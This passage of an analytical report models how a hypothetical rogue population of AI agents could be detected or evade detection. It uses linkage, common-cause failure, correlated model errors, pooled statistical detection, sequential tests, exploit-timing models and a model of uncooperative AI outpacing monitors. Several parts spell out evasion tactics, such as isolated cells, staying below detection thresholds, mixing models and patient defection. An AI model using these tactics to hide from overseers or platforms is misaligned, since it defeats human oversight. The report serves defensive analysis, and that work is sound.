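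Crawley and Tanaka hold the loss fraction, μ, constant, so an agent is as likely to be discovered in a population of twenty as in one of twenty thousand. They mention a fraction that varies with population size, μ(N), as a natural extension for cases where larger populations attract more detection. The version here is this report's own, and its numbers are illustrative.

Linkage gives one reason for μ to rise with N. Suppose that in each interval people detect a fraction a of the agents, and that each detection exposes everybody else with probability r. An agent can drop out through its own detection or through any of the roughly aN others, so:

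μ(N) ≈ μ0 + r × a × N

where μ0 covers all the losses that do not depend on size. In the terms used earlier, the total loss from linkage grows as the square of the population, so s is 2 for that part. The table keeps the figures from the example, with κ at 1, μ0 at 0.2 and a at 0.01.

| Linkage r | Loss fraction at 1,000 agents | Sizes at which the average population grows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | Above 463 |
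| 0.001 | 21% | About 570 to 7,400 |
| 0.002 | 22% | About 860 to 1,990 |
| 0.0025 | 22.5% | None |

The upper limit appears because collaboration has diminishing returns. Each doubling of the population removes about 2.4 per cent of the remaining failures but also doubles the losses from linkage. A one-in-400 chance that a detection exposes everyone is enough to prevent growth at any size.

Whether growth levels off at the upper limit depends on how exposure is spread across detections. If every detection exposed about one in a thousand of the other agents, a population that overshot 7,400 would shrink back towards it, and growth would level off much as Segerie expected. If one detection in a thousand exposed all the others, the average loss would be the same, but the population would keep growing until one of those detections exposed it all, rather than settling around 7,400.

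Crawley and Tanaka also obtain a lower and an upper limit from congestion. If the agents' useful joint work peaks at 1,500 agents and then declines because coordination takes up too much of it, the average population grows only when it is between about 761 and 2,610 agents. They point out that a population could avoid this decline by leaving surplus agents idle or dividing into independent groups.

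Dividing into isolated cells would also remove the limit that linkage imposes, since a detection in one cell would not expose the others. But an isolated cell gets no help from the others, and with r at 0.001, a cell of fewer than about 570 agents shrinks. Small cells are therefore a good defence only for agents that can acquire resources alone. Agents that need several hundred partners to break into anything have to communicate with them, and that communication leaves the sort of trail that raises r.

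### When a shared cause decides the outcome

Linkage can expose more agents when somebody follows a trail from one that has been detected. Agents can also be caught or missed together without a trail, because they have something in common. Copies of one model probably fill in a form in much the same way, so a filter that recognises one may recognise them all. If the agents pay from a single wallet, freezing it stops every payment, and if they rent from a single host, that host can shut them all down.

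Suppose a population makes 100,000 interactions, each with a detection probability p of 0.00001. If detections are independent, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. Now suppose that all the agents use the same tool, and that the platforms' filters are equally likely to be able or unable to recognise it. If they can, p is 0.00002, and if they cannot, p is 0. The average p is unchanged, but the chance of at least one detection falls to half of 1 − e^(−2), or 43 per cent. It can never pass 50 per cent, however many interactions the population makes.

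Both cases average one detection per population, so if fewer populations have any detections, those that do must have more of them. Among populations with at least one detection, the average is 1.6 if the interactions are independent and 2.3 if they share the tool. Correlation therefore lowers the chance that a population has any detections but increases its loss when it does.

The chance of detection falls only when one unknown fact applies to all the interactions at once. If p were instead 0 for half of the interactions and 0.00002 for the other half, the sum would be the same as before, and the chance of detection would again be 63 per cent. Very little correlation is needed to lower it. In the shared-tool example, the correlation coefficient between any two interactions is only 0.00001, but it applies to every pair among 100,000 interactions.

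Engineers have long faced this problem with backup equipment. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, calls multiple failures that come from shared root causes a "common cause failure", and ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* lists vibration, temperature and improper maintenance as examples of such causes. Two pumps that each fail one time in a thousand when needed would fail together one time in a million if their failures were independent, but they will fail together far more often if the same technician has miscalibrated both.

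The beta-factor model is a simple way to allow for this. It splits each component's failure rate into a share β from common causes and a share 1 − β from causes specific to that component. (This β is unrelated to the collaboration measure above.) The model assumes that a common cause makes every component in the group fail at the same time, according to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*. Punnekkat, a researcher at Mälardalen University in Sweden, says the model has become the de facto standard because the international safety standard IEC 61508 considers it.

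For example, if 100 agents each have a detection hazard of 0.0001 a day and the beta factor is 0.1, each agent's own hazard is 0.00009 a day, and a common cause that catches all 100 has a hazard of 0.00001 a day. The average number of agents lost per day is the same as without common causes. Detections come about 10 per cent less often, but roughly one in 900 removes all 100 agents. Over a year, the chance of losing all the agents at once is about 0.4 per cent. If the agents were independent, the chance of losing all of them on any one day would be negligible.

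A larger population is no better protected against such an event. The formula (d/b)^N0 approaches zero as the number of founders rises, but it assumes that their lines die out independently, and a common cause can end them all together. In the beta-factor model, a common cause does not become more likely as the population grows, whereas exposure through linkage does. With r at 0.01 and h at 0.0001, the hazard of linked exposure is 0.00001 a day for ten agents and 0.01 a day for 10,000, while the common-cause hazard in the illustration is 0.00001 a day for both. In practice, a shared cause would often catch only part of a population, such as the agents on one host, which the beta-factor model cannot represent.

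### Evidence from programs and language models

A population might try to avoid common causes by running different models or having its agents write their tools separately. Software engineers once had similar hopes for N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a computer takes a majority vote on the outputs. Reliability calculations for this method assumed the programs would fail independently.

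In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 trial cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 cases with more than one failure.

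In one of the subtle shared mistakes, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that ordinary testing may remove individual slips but leave misunderstandings that many people share. They warned that the result might not extend to other programs, and concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

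Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of the students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the trial cases. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected under independence. The excess was larger among programs in the same language, which failed together 17 to 155 times as often as expected. Most of the shared failures occurred because many agents calculated the circle that passes through three points when the task needed the smallest circle that contains them.

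Changing the language or the agent system did not eliminate shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages for which Ron and colleagues could calculate a correlation, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same cases. Diversity still helped. When three programs voted, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and the worst result fell from 10,469 to 419. A rogue population that mixed its models might likewise reduce, but not eliminate, the common causes of detection.

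Language models also tend to give the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they had different developers and architectures. This suggests that a mixed population of better models may be less diverse than it appears.

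Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how much independent information such a group contains. Nine models from seven families each classified the relation between two sentences in 1,000 examples, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 examples, while independence predicted fewer than one. With k models and an average error correlation of φ, the effective number of independent votes is:

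k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Models from the same family tend to have more correlated errors than models from different families. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 configurations of models to check product data, measured an average error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two models that differed only in the random seed used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Errors would probably be more correlated in a rogue population of exact copies than in any of these pairs.

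None of these studies measured detection. Kohli's models were wrong about a third of the time, whereas detection may happen once in many thousands of interactions, so a correlation of 0.39 between errors cannot be used directly as a beta factor. Still, the studies make a beta factor of zero hard to defend. They also apply to defenders, because platforms that screen sign-ups with related models may all miss the same agents, even if the companies are unconnected.

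### Why surviving agents seem to get harder to find

In the shared-tool example, if a population makes 100,000 interactions without detection, the chance that p is 0 rises from 50 per cent to 88 per cent. The next 100,000 interactions then have a 10 per cent chance of exposing the tool, compared with 43 per cent for the first 100,000. This drop comes entirely from the new evidence about the tool, since the agents and the filters have not changed.

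Demographers found this effect in death rates. *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality* (Vaupel, Manton and Stallard, 1979) presents life tables for populations whose members differ in frailty, a number that multiplies a person's hazard. Frail people tend to die first, so the survivors have lower frailty on average, and the group's death rate rises more slowly than the hazard of any person in it.

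The same selection can make the observed hazard fall even when no individual's hazard changes. Vaupel and Yashin (1983), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, illustrate this with released prisoners. Suppose 60 per cent of them reoffend at a constant hazard of 0.06 and the rest at 0.01. The observed rate starts at 0.04, drops to about 0.028 after 20 units of time and continues towards 0.01. None of the prisoners in the example reforms, though a researcher might conclude from the falling rate that they gradually do.

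If frailty has an average of 1 and follows a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities, the result is simple. Let H be the accumulated hazard for somebody of average frailty and γ the variance of frailty at the start. Vaupel and Missov (2014), in *Unobserved population heterogeneity*, give these formulas:

average frailty of survivors = 1/(1 + γH)

chance of surviving = (1 + γH)^(−1/γ)

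The observed hazard at any time equals the hazard for average frailty times the average frailty of the survivors. The table applies the second formula to rogue populations that differ in how easy they are to detect, using illustrative values of γ.

| Accumulated hazard H | Chance of no detection if all are alike | With γ = 1 | With γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 14% | 33% | 58% |
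| 5 | 0.7% | 17% | 47% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 9% | 40% |

The differences start small but grow with the number of agents added. In the simple model of a growing population, the chance of adding more than M agents before the first detection was e^(−M/693). When γ is 1, it becomes 1/(1 + M/693). The median rises only from 480 agents to 693, but the chance of adding more than 2,100 agents rises from 5 per cent to about 25 per cent. The average number added becomes infinite, because the chance of reaching a given size undetected falls too slowly as that size increases. An estimate of p from typical populations would be of little use for understanding the very large ones.

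Selection also hides improvements in detection. Vaupel and Missov show that if one group's hazard is always a fixed multiple of another's, the observed hazards of the two groups still converge. Suppose γ is 1 and defenders are twice as vigilant from the beginning. When H would otherwise have reached 5, the hazard of the populations still undetected is only 9 per cent higher than it would have been without the extra vigilance. The benefit shows up in the share of populations still undetected, which is 9 per cent instead of 17 per cent.

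A falling rate of discovery could therefore mean that agents are learning to hide, that defenders are becoming careless, or that defenders have already found the easy cases. Vaupel and Yashin give the example of oil exploration, where finding a given amount of oil took more and more drilling over a century. This could have happened even if geologists were getting better at finding oil, because the largest and most accessible fields tend to be found first.

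When a single rogue population loses its members one at a time, how far the hazard falls depends on what new agents inherit. If they copy the tools and habits of the surviving agents, they start with the survivors' low frailty, and the population becomes harder to detect even if no agent understands why. If each new agent chooses its tools and hosts afresh, some agents in every generation will be easy to detect. But copying also makes the agents more alike, so a filter that detects one of them may then detect nearly all.

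## Defenders who pool weak signals and learn from each discovery

The models so far treat each interaction as a separate chance of detection, so an interaction that escapes notice has no further effect. In practice it usually leaves a record, and defenders can examine thousands of records together. Suppose a platform measures how long each new user takes to fill in its sign-up form, and a rogue population's agents are faster than people by an average of 0.02 standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how much people's times vary.) An analyst can learn almost nothing from a single form, because 49 per cent of people are faster than the average agent, but much more from ten thousand.

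### How small differences add up

If each interaction shifts a measurement by δ standard deviations, n interactions shift the total by nδ. The random variation in the total grows only in proportion to √n, because unusually slow people partly cancel out unusually fast ones. Relative to that variation, the shift is nδ/√n, or δ√n. With δ at 0.02, this is 2 standard deviations after 10,000 interactions and 4 after 40,000.

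Suppose the analyst raises an alert when the total is more than 4 standard deviations from normal, which happens by chance about three times in 100,000. The table compares this rule with the simple model, with p set so that the two agree at 40,000 interactions. The numbers are illustrative.

| Interactions examined | Shift in standard deviations | Chance of an alert with pooling | Chance in the simple model |
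|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1 | 0.1% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 2% | 16% |
| 40,000 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 90,000 | 6 | 98% | 79% |
| 160,000 | 8 | 99.997% | 94% |

With pooling, the risk stays close to zero for a long time and then rises steeply. It goes from 10 to 90 per cent between about 18,500 and 69,700 interactions, compared with 6,100 and 132,900 in the simple model. A population would therefore be less likely to be caught very early, but also less likely to grow very large through luck. A trial of 2,500 interactions would almost certainly raise no alert and would be a poor guide to what happens at 90,000.

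The factor √n assumes that the errors are independent. If the platform redesigns its form and everybody slows down a little, those errors don't cancel. When every pair of measurements has a correlation of ρ, the shift becomes δ√n/√(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which can never exceed δ/√ρ. Even with ρ at 0.0001, the limit is 2 standard deviations, so the analyst's expected total would never reach 4. Correlated errors are also why Kohli's nine language models were worth only about two independent votes.

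### The square-root law

Researchers who study hidden messages have already worked out the consequences of pooling. Ker's *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* describes police who have seized a computer full of pictures, some of which may contain parts of a secret message. Even the best test for a single picture gives many false positives, so if the police tested every picture, they would find "evidence" on an innocent person's computer too. They therefore have to combine the scores into one judgement about the whole collection.

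When the police use the average score, the shift grows as √N for a collection of N pictures, as in the sign-up example. The amount of data someone can hide without changing the test's error rate therefore also grows only as √N. Someone with four times as many pictures could hide only twice as much at the same risk. Ker ran tens of millions of simulated tests on images and found that pooling could very reliably detect messages that took up a tiny proportion of the available space.

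Evidence accumulates more slowly if the scores often take extreme values. Ker shows that when the scores are so extreme that their variance is infinite, the shift grows as N^(1 − 1/ν), where ν is a number between 1 and 2 that describes how common the extremes are. If ν is 1.5, the shift grows as the cube root of N, and doubling it takes eight times as many pictures instead of four. In Ker's image tests, ν was close to the borderline of 2. Data from a hosting company could behave similarly, since a few customers place enormous orders.

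Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, proved a square-root law for radio. A sender transmits to a receiver while a warden listens, and both of them hear random noise. Let α be the chance that the warden raises a false alarm when the sender is silent, and β the chance that the warden misses a real transmission. A warden who ignored the evidence and guessed would have α + β = 1, so the evidence is nearly worthless if the sum stays close to 1. The theorem has two parts:

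- Suppose the sender and receiver share a long enough secret, and the sender knows a lower limit on the warden's noise. Then in n uses of the channel the sender can reliably transmit a number of bits proportional to √n while keeping α + β above 1 − ε, for any ε above zero.
- If the number of bits grows faster than √n, then as n increases, either the warden's chance of error approaches zero or the receiver can't reliably decode the message.

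The amount that can pass unnoticed therefore keeps growing, but the amount per use of the channel shrinks towards zero. In the sign-up example, keeping δ√n below a limit c means keeping δ below c/√n, so the total deviation, nδ, must stay below c√n. If c is 2, 10,000 interactions can deviate by a total of 200 standard deviations, but a million can deviate by only 2,000. A population that behaved the same way as it grew would eventually pass any threshold, however slightly its agents differed from people.

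The law applies only when there is some difference to detect. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) proves it for a wider class of noisy channels, provided that no mixture of active signals looks exactly like silence to the adversary. Similarly, if a rogue population's records had the same distribution as ordinary customers' records in every respect that a platform measures, δ would be zero and pooling would achieve nothing. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) also describes a type of channel in which hidden traffic can grow in proportion to n.

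The warden in Bash and colleagues' proof is also better informed than most companies, because it knows exactly how the noise behaves and which channel to watch. A platform can only estimate how its honest customers behave, and their habits change with every holiday and sales campaign. When δ is as small as 0.02, an error in that estimate could easily be larger than the difference the analyst is looking for.

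### Why the speed of activity matters

Ker assumes that the police have a fixed number of pictures, and says that people who monitor a network need a different theory because they receive evidence over time. If an analyst checked the running total every day against the same threshold of 4 standard deviations, the total would eventually cross it by chance, even if there were no rogue agents.

Sequential tests deal with this problem. One of the best known is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page devised in the 1950s for factory inspection. Each day the analyst measures how far the number of sign-ups is above normal, x, in standard deviations, and updates a total:

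new total = old total + x − k, or zero if that is negative

The allowance k makes the total drift back to zero in normal times. The analyst raises an alert when the total passes a threshold h. For example, a platform might have 10,000 honest sign-ups a day with a standard deviation of 100, and its analyst might set k to 0.5 and h to 5. The averages are approximate.

| Rogue sign-ups a day | Average days until an alert | Rogue sign-ups by then |
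|---|---|---|
| 0 | 940 (a false alarm) | 0 |
| 25 | 140 | 3,500 |
| 50 | 38 | 1,900 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 4 | 800 |

In the simple model, the last column would be the same for every rate above zero. Here, a slower population gets more sign-ups before an alert. At 25 sign-ups a day, it adds 0.25 standard deviations, which is less than the allowance, so the total usually falls back and an alert comes only after a run of busy days. Slow growth is safer only when it adds less than the allowance.

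The benefit depends on which test the platform uses. If the analyst lowers k to 0.125 and raises h to about 13, false alarms are as rare as before, but the test detects 25 sign-ups a day in about 82 days instead of 140. It takes longer to detect 100 a day, 15 days instead of 10. A platform can run both tests if its staff can handle twice as many false alarms. It is also hard for a growing population to keep its sign-ups slow. If the population doubles every 10 days and its sign-ups keep pace, they rise from 25 a day to 100 in 20 days.

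### Linking records and coping with false alarms

An analyst can pool interactions only after connecting them. Suppose a population spreads 40,000 interactions evenly over 100 platforms. Each platform sees 400 interactions, which shift its total by 0.4 standard deviations, far too little to notice. If the platforms share their scores, they can add up the 100 scores and divide by √100, which gives 4 standard deviations, the same as pooling all 40,000 interactions directly. Each platform would need to share only one number and no customer records, but they would all have to measure the same thing and suspect that it mattered.

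Honest records also dilute the evidence. If the 40,000 interactions make up 1 per cent of the 4 million records on a single platform, and the analyst pools all the records, the shift is 0.01 × 0.02 × √4,000,000, or 0.4 standard deviations. To get back to 4, the analyst has to pick out the records that came from one source. A shared payment card makes this possible, so the features that raise linkage after a detection also make the first detection more likely.

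Sorting records into groups can produce false alarms. If the analyst groups 4 million records in a million different ways and tests each group, about 32 will exceed 4 standard deviations by chance. The problem is worse when the events are rare. Suppose a platform has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to a rogue population, and its filter flags 90 per cent of the rogue accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others.

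| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue | 1,000 | 900 |
| All others | 9,999,000 | 99,990 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 100,890 |

The filter catches nine rogue accounts in ten, but only 0.9 per cent of the accounts it flags are rogue. One person would need about nine years to check every flagged account at ten minutes each. For half of the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only one honest account in 11,000. Ker thought that, for most hiding methods, error rates as low as one in 100,000 were impossible to reach from a single picture, and a single sign-up form probably contains less information than a picture.

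Human crime adds to the problem. If human fraudsters held 100,000 of the other accounts and the filter flagged 90 per cent of those too, an analyst would find a hundred fraudsters' accounts for every one that belonged to a rogue agent.

Combining evidence about the same account can overcome a low base rate. Suppose the platform has three filters with these error rates, and their errors are independent. All three would flag 729 of the rogue accounts and only about 10 of the others, so nearly 99 per cent of the accounts flagged by all three would be rogue. Real filters would do worse because the same unusual but honest customers would set off all three. For example, a traveller with a new card and a borrowed computer might trigger every filter.

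### What changes after a discovery

What defenders learn from one discovery can raise the chance of the next. Suppose p is 0.00001 until defenders find the first rogue agent, then rises tenfold. The expected number of interactions to the next discovery falls from 100,000 to 10,000. For the population of 694 agents in the earlier illustration, the expected time falls from about two weeks to a day and a half. If every further discovery raised p tenfold again until p reached 1, the next five together would take only about 11,000 interactions, so about 90% of the time before the population was fully exposed would come before the first discovery.

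Defenders can also apply new knowledge to old records. Suppose a platform has kept records of 20,000 rogue interactions, and its original filters had a probability of p = 0.00001 of detecting each one. The chance that they detected at least one was 18 per cent. If staff recheck the records with a new filter that has p = 0.0001, the chance rises to 86 per cent. A population can therefore become easier to detect without doing anything new, as long as platforms keep their records.

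None of this happens unless somebody acts on the discovery. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, cite a finding that about 30 per cent of published software flaws still had no patch after a month. They also describe how the Chinese army's espionage continued even though targets frequently discovered it, because many organisations did not keep their defences up to date. In cases like these, p hardly changes after a discovery.

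The two sides may also learn different things from the same event. When an analyst closes an account as payment fraud, the agents can see that the account failed and may change whatever they think gave it away, while the analyst has learned nothing about rogue AI. If defenders quietly watch the account without closing it, they learn about the agents and give them no reason to change. The company must then be willing to keep losing money to the account while it watches.

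### Methods that nobody has noticed yet

Axelrod and Iliev built a model of when an attacker should use a secret way into a computer system, given that using it may reveal it. Two probabilities in the model bear on detection. Stealth, S, is the chance that the method will still work in the next period, such as a year, if the attacker uses it now. Persistence, P, which is not the detection probability p, is the chance that it will still work if the attacker leaves it alone. Persistence is less than 1 because somebody else may find and fix the weakness, so the attacker can lose a method without ever using it.

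In the model, the importance of the situation, or the stakes, varies from one period to the next. The attacker uses the method only when the stakes reach a chosen threshold. Let a be the chance that they do, G the average gain when they do, and w a discount for gains that come a year later. The value V of the method is then:

V = a(G + wSV) + (1 − a)wPV

Solving for V gives:

V = aG/[1 − wP + aw(P − S)]

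Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with stakes set by the roll of a die, a discount of 0.9 and a Persistence of 0.8. If Stealth is only 0.1, the best policy is to wait for a roll of 3 or higher, and the method is worth 4.29. If Stealth is also 0.8, using the method adds no risk of losing it, so the attacker should use it every time, and it is worth 12.5. Higher Persistence favours waiting because the attacker is less likely to lose the method in the meantime. They cite the Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant and escaped detection for 17 months, as an example of good Stealth and poor Persistence, a combination that favours early use.

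They warn defenders not to judge their own weaknesses by what they see when the stakes are low. A rogue population might likewise hold methods it had never used, which defenders could not find by pooling signals. But it has to pay bills every month, so the stakes of upkeep are nearly constant. In the model, the best policy under constant stakes is to use a method immediately and for as long as it works. Upkeep interactions are therefore likely to keep producing evidence, even if the population saves its best methods for a crisis.

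The model's values are hard to estimate in practice. A critic on a University of Kent blog complained that using it means guessing some probabilities and measuring things that can't be measured. But Axelrod and Iliev offer two benchmarks. Attacks that used a zero-day flaw, meaning one unknown to the software's maker, lasted 312 days on average. If the chance of an attack ending were the same each day, about 31 per cent would last a year. Researchers independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of several hundred browser flaws over three years, which puts Persistence at about 0.98 a year or more. On these figures, an attacker is much more likely to lose a method by using it than by waiting.

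*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) provided better data on how long software flaws persist before becoming public. The study, from the American research organisation RAND, covered 207 zero-day exploits, or programs that take advantage of such flaws. A private group had held them at various times between 2002 and 2016. Their average life expectancy was 6.9 years. A quarter of the flaws became public within 1.51 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.53 years. The likely range for the average was 5.39 to 8.84 years, according to The Hill's *Government-held security vulnerabilities last for years*.

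If flaws faced a constant hazard and lasted 6.9 years on average, a quarter would be gone after 1.98 years and three quarters after 9.57. The real flaws matched the second figure but disappeared faster at the start. This would happen if some flaws were easier to find than others, though the difference is small. Ablon found no characteristic that reliably separated long-lived flaws from short-lived ones, probably because there was too little data.

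The rate of rediscovery depended heavily on the length of the period studied. Other people found and published 0.87 per cent of the group's flaws over 90 days, 5.7 per cent over a year, and 40 per cent over the whole 14 years. At a steady rate, the 90-day figure would give only 3.5 per cent over a year. Ablon used the median across periods, which would be lower than the average for short periods if discoveries come in bursts. A defender who watched for a few months could therefore underestimate the risk over several years. Ablon cautioned that the results apply only to similar collections, and the group's collection was a stand-in for a government's stockpile.

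A later RAND report found shorter lifetimes in a dataset drawn from the public catalogue of known flaws. In the two categories of software whose flaws lasted longest, the averages were 1,115 and 1,078 days, or about three years. The method may explain part of the difference, because a public catalogue leaves out flaws that nobody has found, whereas Ablon's calculation allowed for them. AI systems now search for flaws too, which should shorten these lifetimes further. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, shorter lifetimes lead attackers to act sooner and for smaller gains.

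All these figures measure how long a weakness stays unknown, which can be very different from how long an intruder goes unnoticed. Defenders can still detect an agent that entered through an undiscovered flaw by observing what it does next.

### When both sides learn

If p rises tenfold after a discovery but the population then makes changes that cut it by a factor of twenty, p ends up at half its original value. The next discovery then takes 200,000 interactions on average, instead of the 10,000 it would have taken without those changes. The surviving agents may also have been harder to notice from the start, as the frailty model predicts, which lowers p further.

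The contest over secret nuclear programmes has been similar. Allison and Herzog (2025) observe in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that tools for building a weapon secretly tend to improve smoothly because companies develop them for commercial reasons. Detection has tended to improve in jumps after a crisis. For example, inspectors gained wider powers after the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme in 1991.

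In their model, the chance of detection depends on the gap between the two sides, R, which is a score for concealment minus a score for detection:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9/(1 + e^(0.4R))

The 0.1 is a minimum, since there is always some chance of discovery. The chance of detection is 98 per cent when detection leads by 10 points, 55 per cent when the sides are level, and 12 per cent when concealment leads by 10 points. Concealment can therefore improve steadily for years with little effect, then quickly remove most of the chance of detection.

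Allison and Herzog start with detection 30 points ahead of concealment and give it two modest upgrades over ten years. The probability of at least one undetected weapons programme is 16 per cent if concealment tools double in capability every three years, and 33 per cent if they double every seven months. Three larger upgrades, beginning in the first year, cut the 16 per cent to 0.3 per cent but barely change the 33 per cent. When concealment improves quickly in the model, bringing an upgrade forward by two years reduces risk more than doubling its size. The scores are invented, and Allison and Herzog call the model a way to structure analysis rather than a forecast. But the timing result is a problem for defenders who wait for their first discovery before they invest in finding more.

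*Dynamical models of AI governability*, a 2026 paper from the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, describes a contest between cooperative and uncooperative AI labour within the companies that use it to build more AI. Uncooperative labour resists oversight and tends to pass this trait on to later systems. The model leaves out agents running in the outside world, so it is only an analogy for a rogue population, but it shows how detection and evasion can feed back on each other.

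The model tracks two stocks. One, m, is everything people and cooperative AI have built to find and correct misbehaviour. The other, e, is everything that makes misbehaviour hard to see. The fraction that monitors can see is m/(m + e). Uncooperative AI adds to e on purpose, but e also grows because AI systems become larger and more complicated. These are the central values:

| Parameter | Central value | Where it comes from |
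|---|---|---|
| Uncooperative share at the start | 5% | An observed 2.5%, with half assumed visible |
| Misbehaviour that monitors can see | 50% | Tests of monitors and records of computer break-ins, with a range of 30% to 90% |
| Cooperative work that accidentally produces uncooperative AI | 6.2% | An assumption that today's share is roughly in balance |
| Rate at which uncooperative work reproduces itself, relative to cooperative work | 1 | A starting assumption |
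| Strength of evasion relative to monitoring, per unit of labour | 2 | Judgement |
| Time for a known problem to halve | About 4 months | Repeated audits of Anthropic's models |

Developers suppress misbehaviour only if they both see it and fix it. At the central values, they have fixed about 56 per cent of what they can see, which is only 28 per cent of all misbehaviour.

With these values, the uncooperative share settles at about 25 per cent. At that level, the equations imply that monitors would see about 34 per cent of misbehaviour instead of 50, so the observed rate would be about 8 per cent. The true share would have risen fivefold, but the observed share only a little more than threefold. The warning signal weakens but does not disappear, because at first most of the growth in e comes from complexity and very little from deliberate evasion.

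EleutherAI treats a share above 10 per cent as high risk, and the share stayed below that threshold in 35 per cent of the futures it sampled. In the central case, about three times as much monitoring would keep the share below 10 per cent, or defenders could fix known problems six times as fast. Faster fixing alone could never bring it below about 8 per cent, because nobody can fix a problem they haven't seen. This suggests that closing a rogue population's accounts more quickly would help less than expected if the platforms were missing most of them.

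The observed rate is a useful but limited guide to whether the outcome will be good. If it is no higher than today's when AI labour equals human labour, the chance of a good outcome rises from 35 to 60 per cent; if it is higher, the chance falls to 29 per cent. But every good path in the sample had a bad counterpart whose observed rate stayed within two percentage points of it indefinitely. Sudden growth in uncooperative AI makes the observed rate visibly rise and then fall, because new evasion methods take time to develop. Gradual growth may cause no such rise, much as slow activity can stay below the allowance in a sequential test.

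The model predicts that if defenders keep improving, newer audits should find more misbehaviour in the same AI system than older audits did. This prediction has some support, as EleutherAI found that Anthropic's published scores tended to rise in this way. The same reasoning favours keeping old platform records and rereading them. The rest of the model has less support. *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control* (2026), a companion post, puts little weight on the model's outputs as predictions, because a rise of only 3 to 4 per cent in how well uncooperative work reproduces itself is enough to turn the central case into a full takeover.

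According to the post, patient defectors are a particularly difficult case. These AI systems behave well almost all the time while they wait for a chance to gain a lot at little risk, like Axelrod and Iliev's attacker with a high threshold, so they would leave few weak signals to pool. A rogue population with bills to pay is less free to do this, though individual members could lie idle while others earned the money.

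EleutherAI also assumes that corrections never fall on cooperative AI by mistake, which removes the problem of false alarms. Defenders who monitor millions of honest customers can't assume this. A reader replying to the companion post pointed out that more detections indicate more misbehaviour only if the false-positive rate has stayed the same. A platform that tightened its filters after finding one rogue agent would probably report many more suspicious accounts the following month, even if there were no more rogue agents to find.

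## Records of repeated crime and shared secrets

Most of the numbers in these models are invented, because nobody has observed a rogue AI population over a period of years. Long records do exist for repeated crime and for secrets kept by large groups of people, and in both activities many small risks add up. Both sets of records contain very little about the people who were never found out.

### How long can a large group keep a secret?

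Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that some popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked Moon landing, would need more people than could plausibly stay silent. His model assumes that everyone who knows the secret has the same small chance of leaking it each year, on purpose or by accident, and that any leak exposes it. Grimes calls this chance p, but u avoids confusion with the detection probability of a single interaction. For N people:

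F = 1 − (1 − u)^N

chance of exposure within t years = 1 − e^(−tF)

F is the chance of at least one leak in a year. When F is small, it is close to uN, so the exponent is roughly u times the number of person-years. This is the simple model with person-years in place of interactions.

Grimes estimated u from three secrets that came out. In 2013, Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, a mass surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA). In 1972, Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left African-American men with syphilis untreated. In 1998, Frederic Whitehurst exposed unreliable forensic work at the FBI.

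| Secret | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

The PRISM figure follows from Grimes's assumption that each secret had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. An even chance means that 6F equals ln 2, or 0.693, so F is 0.1155. Then (1 − u)^30,000 is 1 − F, or 0.8845, and u is 0.00000409.

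Grimes used the lowest of the three rates to calculate the largest group that would have at most a 5 per cent chance of exposure. The last column gives the result for the highest rate.

| Years of secrecy | Largest group, lowest leak rate | Largest group, highest leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,521 | 42 |
| 10 | 1,257 | 21 |
| 20 | 628 | 10 |
| 50 | 251 | 4 |
| 100 | 125 | 2 |

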